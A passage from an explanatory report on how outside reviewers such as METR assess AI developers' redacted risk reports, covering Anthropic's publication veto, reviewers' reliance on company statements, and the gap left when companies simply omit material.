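Anthropic also had the right to block publication of either 2026 review entirely, but it never used it, even when a reviewer found its evidence inadequate. But a reviewer that knows about a veto may soften its language without being asked, and readers can't detect that. One safeguard was that Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants companies in future reviews to keep only the power to remove sensitive details.

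Other arrangements are looser. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with several developers in which any company could withdraw without the public finding out, as long as it did so before approving the use of its private information. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says that outsiders who test an OpenAI model before release need the company's approval to publish, while those who test the released product independently don't.

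METR also had to trust much of what Anthropic told it. It planned to check the company's written answers by interviewing employees, but had done only one interview by the time it published in 2025. That employee's account broadly matched the written answers. METR couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

The most serious gap is that METR's reviews didn't cover material left out of the report entirely. In March METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included the other information it had shared privately. In May there were no redactions to review, but the section relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR didn't judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A company can therefore avoid criticism of its redactions by writing less, and California's redaction rule has the same weakness. A reviewer could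 close the gap by also stating whether the company showed it anything missing from the report that would change a reader's mind.

Who decides whether a review takes place also matters. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports. The Trust had not done so when The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covered the August 2026 report, in which Anthropic had redacted an entire incident. METR published reviews of two sections of that report in October and November. Once the Illinois audits begin, large developers there will not be able to decide whether they are audited or veto the findings.
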